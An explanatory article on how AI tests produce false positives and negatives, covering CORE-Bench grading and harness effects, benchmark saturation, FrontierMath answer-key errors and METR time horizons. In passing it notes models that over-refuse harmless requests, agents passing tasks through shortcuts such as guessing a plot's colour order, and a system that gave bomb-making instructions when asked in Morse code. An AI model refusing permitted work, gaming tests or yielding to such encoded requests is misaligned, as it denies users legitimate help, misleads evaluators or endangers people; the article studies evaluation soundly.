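# Making AI tests harder as models improve, and reading their results without false positives or false negatives

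## What an AI test claims, and the two ways it can be wrong

AI evaluation means giving a model tasks and drawing a conclusion about it from the results. Developers evaluate a new model to learn whether it improves on the last one and whether they can safely release it. Buyers use published scores to choose between products, and governments use them to judge how people might misuse a model. Much of this work relies on benchmarks, which keep the tasks and scoring method fixed so that people can compare models.

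Most of these models are large language models, which started out as programs that continue a text. Many now work as agents, using a computer step by step to finish a longer job. A test of such a model can go wrong in two ways. A false positive means concluding that the model has an ability or habit it lacks, and a false negative means missing one it has. Following one test from its tasks to the conclusion people drew from it shows where both errors arise.

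### One test, from task to claim

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by running its code and data, a common chore in science. The benchmark uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, with 45 set aside for testing. At the hardest level, the model gets the code, the data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. The model has to install the right libraries, work out which command to run, run it, and search the output for answers to questions such as "Report the test accuracy of the neural network after epoch 10."

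A language model only produces text, so it also needs a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, and repeats the cycle until the model submits its answers. Siegel and colleagues wrote one called CORE-Agent. Their grader, the part of a test that marks answers right or wrong, was also a program. The team had run each paper's code three times by hand and computed the range in which the result of another run should fall 95% of the time. An answer inside that range passed, and a task counted as solved only if all its answers passed. The score was the share of tasks solved. In September 2024 the best agent scored 21%.

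The last step is the claim, which goes further than the score. The 21% describes results on 45 tasks with one harness and one grader, but people want to make a claim about whether AI can reproduce research. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the same steps for benchmarks in general. Someone picks a phenomenon, chooses a task to represent it, scores the task with a metric, and then makes a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

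Results from late 2025 showed how much the middle of the chain matters. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, scored 42% on *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's hardest level, with the CORE-Agent harness. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in Claude Code, the company's own harness, and it scored 78%. He also found faults in the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's makers, reports a score of 95% after they corrected those faults. The older Opus 4.1 does better with the other harness, scoring 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code on the public leaderboard, so a score describes a model and a harness together.

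### What a model can do and what it tends to do

CORE-Bench is a capability test, which means it tests what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". Testers don't observe a capability directly, but infer it from performance on a particular day in a particular setup.

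A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do. Researchers write prompts designed to elicit a tendency, such as flattering the user or relying on a social stereotype, and count how often it appears. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes this as the usual method. Safety testers need both capability tests and behaviour tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that dangerous capabilities create the hazard, and the model's propensity to use them affects how likely the harm is.

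Capability tests and behaviour tests need opposite handling. In a capability test, the tester wants the model's best effort and may coach it, give it tools or let it try again. Coaching would ruin a behaviour test, which measures what the model does when nobody pushes it. Behaviour tests also tend to need a second test for the opposite fault. For example, a model that refused everything would look excellent if it were tested only on refusing harmful requests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models which score well at refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of needless refusal.

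### No error without a claim

The terms false positive and false negative come from fields such as medicine, where a patient either has the disease or does not. With an AI test, there is no such fact to check the result against until somebody writes down the claim being tested.

Opus 4.5's 95% is a true positive if the claim is that the model can answer set questions by running the code of these papers, but it might be a false positive if the claim is that the model can do the job of checking whether research reproduces. The makers note in their post that they kept only code that runs in under 45 minutes, and that they ask for a few results from each paper, not all of them. A larger gap is that Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code was sure to run, because they wanted to test agents, not catch bad papers. A person who checks reproducibility for a living has to recognise the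 papers that fail, and the benchmark contains none.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) went on to test some of the wider claims. On 19 new tasks, most of them from physics, engineering and economics, the best agents scored 100%. In a small randomised experiment on 20 further papers, people working by hand took about 2.1 times as long as people working with an agent, and the agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions essentially alone. This is decent evidence that agents are useful in this job, but weaker evidence that they get the answer right, because the researchers had no checked results to compare with beyond the numbers printed in the papers, and the participants were five of the study's authors.

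Saying that a model "can" do a task also leaves open how reliably it does it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. A model that solves a task on 75% of attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but will succeed all three times only 42% of the time. It is therefore true that the model can do the task, but false that it will do it whenever a customer asks.

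### Wrong marks and wrong conclusions

A grader can also err on a single answer. Passing a wrong answer is a false accept, and failing a right one is a false reject. These errors may or may not lead to a wrong conclusion about the model.

In one CORE-Bench task, the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs, using a language model to flag suspicious passages, and compared each grade with what the agent had done. They found errors in 15 tasks: seven had faulty grading, four were impossible to solve (one needed a dataset from a dead web address), three had unclear questions and one had a wrong answer key. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had a defect. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the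 order in which the plotting software assigns colours. A correct guess is a false accept if the claim is that the agent reproduced the result, but not if the claim is only that it gave the right label.

A little algebra shows what such errors do to a score. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the model really solves, *r* the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

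score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose the grader rejects one right answer in five and never accepts a wrong one. A model that really solves 20% of the tasks scores 16%, a loss of four points that few people would notice. A model that really solves 95% scores 76%, and the grader's errors look like a limit on the model. This fits what happened on CORE-Bench. The top score was about 20% when its makers wrote the grader, and the faults came to light only when a strong model produced many right answers for it to reject. In the formula, false accepts raise weak models' scores most, though on CORE-Bench the weak models often failed too early to reach the shortcuts. The two errors can also cancel. If a model really solves 50% of the tasks and both error rates are 20%, it scores 50%, which is accurate even though one mark in five is wrong.

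Whether wrong marks lead to a wrong conclusion depends on how people use the score. CORE-Bench had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5 fell just short with 78%, but correcting the wrong marks raised its score to 95%. For that decision, a few false rejects had produced a false negative about the model, which would have stood if Carlini had not checked the failures one by one.

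### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but needed one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. That single run is enough to show that such an agent can get an app into the store with very little help.

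A success carries this weight only if the model did not remember the answer from its training data, did not cheat by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, and was unlikely to pass by luck. Even then, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, one success under favourable conditions shows that something is feasible but gives little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have run into a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a button that its harness could not press. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it cannot read.

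Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the corrected version of CORE-Bench. At the same reasoning setting, it solved 51% of the tasks in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness. Nadgir and colleagues found that much of the gap arose because, in CORE-Agent, the model often gave up on running the paper's code and tried to read the answer off a picture of a chart, which worked only about half the time. GPT-5.4 solved every task at least once across the harnesses they tried. Counting only the best run for each task includes some luck, but the 51% probably still didn't measure a limit of the model. Even the version of a harness can matter. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one. Anthropic tells its own engineers that if a frontier model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is most likely broken.

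The textbook section *Limitations* gives the general rule that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A failure is still some evidence that the model lacks the ability, since otherwise no test could reassure anybody. That evidence gets stronger as testers rule out other explanations by showing that the task is solvable, trying several harnesses, and allowing more time and money. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and a negative result is about as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

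Behaviour tests, like capability tests, can produce false negatives. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A positive result is less conclusive than in a capability test, because one bad answer shows only that the behaviour can occur. Establishing a tendency requires measuring how often the behaviour occurs, which takes many trials in realistic conditions.

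### What an alarm is worth

Even a test with known, modest error rates can mislead when what it tests for is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have an ability, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test would flag about 45 models correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of the flagged models would lack the ability.

| | Has the ability | Lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
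| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms, 45 (32%) are true. The test classifies 90% of each kind of model correctly, but most alarms are false because far more models lack the ability than have it. The all-clears are much more reliable, with only 5 of the 860 wrong.

The same arithmetic is a problem for software that tries to detect AI-written text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human-written and AI-written essays. When 1% of all essays are AI-written, only about 16% of the essays it flags are actually AI-written. When half of all essays are AI-written, that figure rises to 95%, even though the detector is the same.

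For a single new model, the equivalent of the base rate is the testers' prior estimate of how likely it is to have the ability, based for instance on its predecessor's results. This estimate changes as models improve. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 models now have the ability. The same test, unchanged, raises 500 alarms, of which 450 are true, so the share of alarms that are correct rises from 32% to 90%. But people who rely on the test for reassurance are worse off, because 50 of its 500 all-clears are now wrong, or one in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred before.

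A second test can remove some false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes were independent, it would flag about 50 of the 140 models the first test flagged, and about 81% of those 50 would be flagged correctly. But independence is hard to achieve, because two tests that contain the same shortcut will tend to give wrong results for the same models.

### Too easy and too hard

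All of this assumes that the test can tell models apart at all, which depends on its difficulty. A task separates two models when its difficulty lies between their abilities, as the glossary of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) puts it. The simplest model from item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam designers use, makes this exact:

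chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose one model has ability 1 and a better one has ability 2. On tasks of difficulty 1.5, they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, and a short test will usually show which is better. They succeed 98.2% and 99.3% of the time on easy tasks, of difficulty −3, and 0.7% and 1.8% of the time on hard tasks, of difficulty 6. The difference in ability is the same in all three cases, but on the easy and hard tasks the gap in success rates is only about one percentage point, while a single task on a 45-task benchmark is worth more than two points.

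When a test is too easy, the best models all score near the top (researchers call this saturation), and a real advance barely moves the score. When it is too hard, every model scores close to zero and readers will naturally conclude that none of them has the ability, which may be a false negative for every model. For this reason, Burden argues that a success rate means little unless the reader knows what the tasks demanded. A model that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but the tasks may have been so trivial that neither model is any good.

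### Whether the test measures what its name says

A test can have a sound grader, a good harness and well-chosen difficulty, and still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark's score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't necessarily predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

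Bean and colleagues examined how well benchmark makers attend to this. They narrowed some 46,000 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts review these against a common list of questions. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, without which a reader cannot tell a real difference between two models from noise. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages describe academic practice up to 2024 and not the whole field.

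Desai and colleagues looked for the problem in the scores themselves. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree more than those of benchmarks that measure different things. Yet pairs of safety benchmarks that share a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often ranked models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since "bias" may well cover several different things. The scoring method also mattered, as benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did.

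Their clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, the model reads, in part, that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and must then answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that merely reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. So a model can look biased only because it reasons badly, and a model that reasons well can get a clean result despite showing bias in ways that BBQ does not test. As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy should rise whether or not they become fairer. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report when they release a model.

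## Why a test stops informing as models improve: expert question sets and a study of sixty benchmarks

Tests of reasoning become less informative as models get better at reasoning. On miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad problems whose proofs a computer can check, the best system solved 29.2% of the problems in 2021 and 99.6% four years later. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) also reports that four systems have solved all 672 problems of another benchmark, PutnamBench, so it can't show which of the four is best.

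Test makers mostly respond by asking experts for harder questions. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced a benchmark of hundreds of new problems by professional mathematicians. Their research group, Epoch AI, keeps nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each answer is a definite mathematical object, often a whole number, so a program can mark it and a guess will almost never be right. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks (*FrontierMath Tier 4*).

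Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, covers far more subjects. Specialists wrote its roughly 2,500 questions. The organisers first tested each question on leading models and dropped it if the models answered correctly so, as expected, every leading model scored below 10% at launch.

FrontierMath scores started lower still, with every model under 2%, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). On Tier 4, Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 88% by June 2026 on a corrected version of the problems. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*, consistent with 40 correct answers out of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that AI had by then solved every Tier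 4 problem at least once, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated after fourteen months.

Few people expected this. Benjamin Todd, a writer more bullish about AI than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, as he reported the next month in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### How much one question can tell

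An answer is informative only if it could have gone either way. Item response theory puts a number on this. Its usual form adds one quantity to the formula given earlier, the question's discrimination *a*, which sets how steeply the chance of success *P* climbs with ability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

A small increase in ability raises *P* at the rate *aP*(1 − *P*). The answer itself is a coin toss with variance *P*(1 − *P*). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the information that one answer carries about ability:

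information = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

A test's total information is the sum of the information from its questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total. With *a* = 1, a question that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information. A question that it has a 98% chance of solving provides 0.0196 units, so a tester needs about thirteen times as many of them for the same precision.

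| Chance of success | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 1,276 |

The table is symmetrical, so if all Tier 4 problems were equally hard, Grok 4's 2% would have been as weak a measure of its ability as GPT-6 Astra's 98% is of Astra's. A test written to defeat every current model is therefore nearly as uninformative at the start as it will be at the end, and is most informative in between, when scores are far from both 0% and 100%.

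Tier 4 is also small, which makes high scores even harder to interpret. A model that would solve 90% of such problems in the long run has about a 7% chance of getting 40 or more right out of 41. The small size makes low scores hard to compare too. When GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13%, it led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem.

Real questions differ in difficulty, so a benchmark gradually loses its ability to distinguish between models. The hardest few questions still separate models after the rest have stopped doing so, which effectively shrinks the benchmark to those few.

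### Sixty benchmarks, and what made them last

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is across 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones cited in large developers' model reports or often cited by other researchers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, they call the benchmark stagnant, because better models may still score differently from one another.

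Their saturation index compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the noise to expect from a test of *n* questions:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

index = e^(−*R*²)

On a 400-question benchmark where the top five models score between 90% and 94%, the expected noise is about 8.6 points, *R* is 0.47 and the index is 0.80. If the scores ran from 70% to 90% instead, the index would be 0.07. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

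The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula used for sampling noise. The ordinary formula divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n* so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results. Dividing by *n* instead lowers the 400-question example from 0.80 to 0.01, from high saturation to low. When they recalculated the index with the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore much better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated. The index also does not measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so a test that every model fails equally badly would count as saturated.

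Age and size had the most consistent effects. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend alone was not statistically significant, but age remained a predictor in the analysis of all the factors together. Larger benchmarks had lower index values. This is partly due to the formula, since a bigger *n* always gives a lower index for the same scores, but more questions also separate models better.

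Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. But the crowdsourced ones tended to be older, so it is hard to say how much the experts contributed. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no visible difference to saturation.

Keeping the questions secret also made no difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. FrontierMath is a useful extra case because OpenAI paid for its development and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the visible problems, they should have done better on those. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 withheld ones. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*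 reports a similar pattern for the next model, which scored 25% on the visible problems and 55% on the withheld ones. Secrecy guards against false positives from memorised answers, but it can't stop a test from saturating when models get better at mathematics.

### Wrong answer keys set a false ceiling

Grading errors can look like a limit on what strong models can do, as they did on CORE-Bench. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will score only about 90%.

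FrontierMath had such a false ceiling. When GPT-5 was new, a researcher at Epoch AI ran it on the benchmark 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once. The count grew more and more slowly and seemed likely to level off below 50%. Pooling every run of every model that Epoch AI had on file raised the figure to 57%. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the researcher guessed that the figure would stay below 70% however many times the runs were repeated.

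In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through them, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. If a third of the problems were unanswerable as marked, no model could have scored much above 67%. This limit matches the earlier estimate, probably partly by luck, because the models of 2025 must have failed some sound problems as well. But errors in the answer key accounted for a good part of what looked like the limit of the models' ability.

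After the correction, GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, Digital Applied reports. The old score amounts to about 17 of 48 problems. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems and repaired twelve. If GPT-5.5 had kept its 17 and solved all twelve repaired problems, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. So it must have solved nearly all of the repaired problems, perhaps with some help from a luckier or better-equipped second run. The ranking of models changed little, since the faulty answer keys had lowered the scores of all the strong models. The errors therefore misled people who used FrontierMath to choose between models much less than people who used it to judge how good the models were.

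Smaller faults had turned up earlier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the staff found one Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader and another with a faulty statement, and raised the scores of several GPT-5 models. On a public problem, several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the question as misprinted. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had given models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) because a growing number of models were reaching the limit.

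Humanity's Last Exam also had wrong answers in its key. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that published research contradicts. The organisers kept only questions that models got wrong, which probably contributed. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the filter drops 76 sound questions and keeps 19. It also keeps all five with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. Wrong keys now make up five of the 24 surviving questions, or 21%, unless reviewers catch them. Any benchmark that filters questions this way will increase its share of wrong keys.

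Statistics can help find flawed questions. Strong models answer a sound question correctly more often than weak models do, which means the question has high discrimination. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the questions with low discrimination had wrong labels. A tester with results from enough models can send those questions to an expert first, instead of paying for a review of the whole set.

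### Harder questions and better-chosen ones

The obvious remedy for saturation is a harder test, such as Tier 4. Professional mathematicians had to write its problems at the edge of their own fields, where errors are hard to spot, and 19 of the 50 problems needed repair or removal. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years, and Tier 4 lasted close to one year.

A wide spread of difficulty keeps a test useful for longer but makes it less precise for current models. Suppose two tests each have 90 questions, all with *a* = 1. The first has every question at difficulty 0, and the second has 30 each at −3, 0 and 3. For a model of ability 0, the first test gives 22.5 units of information and the second only 10.2. For a later model of ability 3, the first gives only 4.1, while the second still gives 8.9. The second test always includes many questions that are too easy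 or too hard for the model taking it, and these add little information.

Adaptive testing avoids most of that waste. Hofmann and colleagues first used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question in six well-known benchmarks. Their method then gives a new model one question, estimates the model's ability, picks the unused question that is most informative for a model of that ability, and repeats. Strong models soon get hard questions and weak models get easy ones, as in some computerised school exams.

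They tested this on snapshots of six models taken during training, when ability should rise steadily. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the method gave steadier results than a random selection of questions and better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark, with one fiftieth as many questions. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured ability was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier selection method.

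The method needs results from many earlier models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. It can also choose only from existing questions. If a model solves the hardest question in the pool 98% of the time, that question may still be the best one available, but asking it will reveal very little about the model. Hofmann and colleagues worked with fairly small models partway through training, which still found many of the questions in these benchmarks hard. A pool of old benchmarks would have few hard questions for the strongest models of late 2026.

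### Putting many tests on one scale

When a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, but models that took both tests can link them. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old benchmark and 10% on the new one, and *a* = 1 throughout. Its ability must be 2.2 units above the difficulty of the old test and 2.2 below that of the new one, so the new test is 4.4 units harder. This lets us compare models that never answered the same question. If an early model scored 50% on the old test and a recent model scored 50% on the new one, the recent model's ability is 4.4 units higher.

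Epoch AI stitches benchmarks together in this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts old and new models on a single scale. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses the same two-parameter formula to build a mathematics version from school-competition problems, both parts of FrontierMath and several other tests. It fixes the scale by giving the older model Claude Sonnet 3.5 a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on the general index. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 a year.

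A common scale shows a trend across several generations of tests, but it cannot add information the tests lack. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, ran from about 133 to 138, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. If every test in the mix is saturated, the newest models will have wide intervals too. Errors in a test's answer key also carry over to the scale. In the example, a model that can solve 15% of the new test but scores 10% because of faulty keys makes the test look about half a unit harder than it is, which shifts every later model's position on the scale.

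Summarizing ability in a single number also means treating it as more or less one thing. If a model improves a lot in mathematics and nowhere else, its score rises without showing that the gain was only in mathematics. METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Readers can picture that unit, but the time horizon also combines many skills into one figure.

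### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems has no answer key to leak or get wrong. It also directly measures whether AI can add to mathematics. News of AI discoveries can't measure this because, as the mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture, "Successes are announced and failures are not." A benchmark fixes the list of problems in advance and counts the failures, but the answers are difficult to mark.

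One option is to choose problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph with some unusual property. Epoch AI has 50 of these, each with its own checking program, and its *Open Problems* names paying the mathematicians as the main cost. The programs can also fail, and in July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. If the object does not exist, no model can pass. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable for this reason, which would set another false ceiling, at an unknown score.

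Adamczewski and Bloom chose formal proofs instead. Their 68 conjectures come from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or took up. Bloom, who curates a website of these questions, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check line by line. Because a disproof counts, the test can include conjectures that turn out to be false. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

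A success on this test is about as solid as AI evidence gets, but a failure is rather weak evidence. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved three more with bigger budgets, repeated attempts and some changes to the setup. The solutions to those three cost from $363 to $1,384 each, so the official limit of $300 would have ruled them out. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and the official run cost about $20,000.

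Requiring a formal proof also hides ability, because a model could make the discovery and then run out of money formalizing the proof. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite.

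Experts can mark ordinary proofs, but this takes a lot of work that someone has to repeat for each new model. In the second round of the First Proof project, about thirty referees reviewed 39 AI submissions on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The graders spent two days together at Harvard, and some proofs were borderline between a small flaw and a failure, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

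A test made of open problems also loses usable questions as they are solved. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may train on those proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes dropping problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the test gets smaller each time, and the remaining problems are probably the hardest.

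Manrique and colleagues designed SqueezeBench so that a problem can still test models after one succeeds at it. One of its ten problems concerns rulers on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. With four marks, the shortest such ruler has them at 0, 1, 4 and 6. No general formula is known, so the benchmark keeps proven lower and upper limits on the shortest length for every number of marks. For 28 marks, the limits are 536 and 585. To replace a limit, a model must prove in Lean that its new one is correct, never worse than the old one, and better for at least one number of marks. The next model must then improve on the new limit.

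Agents using Claude Opus 5 made 82 accepted improvements to the 20 limits. Agents using two newer Claude models started from there and made 60 more, improving 19 of the 20. With one possible exception, these improvements only caught up with published mathematics. The second group also had more time and a second model to consult, so the figures do not show how much better the newer models are. The checker cannot confirm every established result. Exhaustive computer searches have established that 585 is the exact answer for 28 marks, but no proof short enough for the benchmark exists. All ten problems come from one branch of combinatorics, and the benchmark will stagnate like any other if models stop finding improvements.

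### Whether the hardest questions measure the right thing

Each of these tests gets harder by moving towards problems that few people can solve and that a machine can mark. Such problems may not test the skill that most people want to know about. A research mathematician also decides which questions are worth asking, and an engineer or a doctor rarely faces a problem with a single checkable answer.

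Some evidence suggests that AI progresses faster on problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress, three of its four measures showed one, and all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically because a program can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, is a set of machine learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. In July 2026, Epoch AI also tested whether models improve at a complicated board game by playing it. A month after Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on Tier 4, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded that models struggle to learn from experience.

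Results can differ even between two sets of expert questions. The software company noze points out in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's tables show Astra at 98% on Tier 4 but last among the listed models on Humanity's Last Exam. Errors in the exam's answer key may explain some of the difference, but the two benchmarks also test different things, since much of the exam covers specialist knowledge outside mathematics.

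Within mathematics, the high scores have been a fair guide to research ability. The model that solved nearly all of Tier 4 was also the only one of five to solve any of Bloom's Erdős problems in the official run, and those problems had no known answers. The objection is much stronger when someone treats 98% on FrontierMath as a measure of research ability in general.

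## Measuring difficulty by human working time: METR's time horizon, 2025 to 2026

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures AI ability in human working time. This unit relates more directly to work than a FrontierMath score, since a score of 98% does not show how much of a person's work a model could take over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and each model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

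The resulting chart became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, and campaigners for slowing AI down cited it. Many people therefore rely on both the trend and the number of hours for the latest model, but the evidence for the trend is much better.

### How METR takes a reading

The first task set had 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest each take a person less than a minute. One of these, picking the shell script out of four files, takes three seconds. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

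METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks under much the same conditions as the models. It records their screens and pays bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR rates the task at two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

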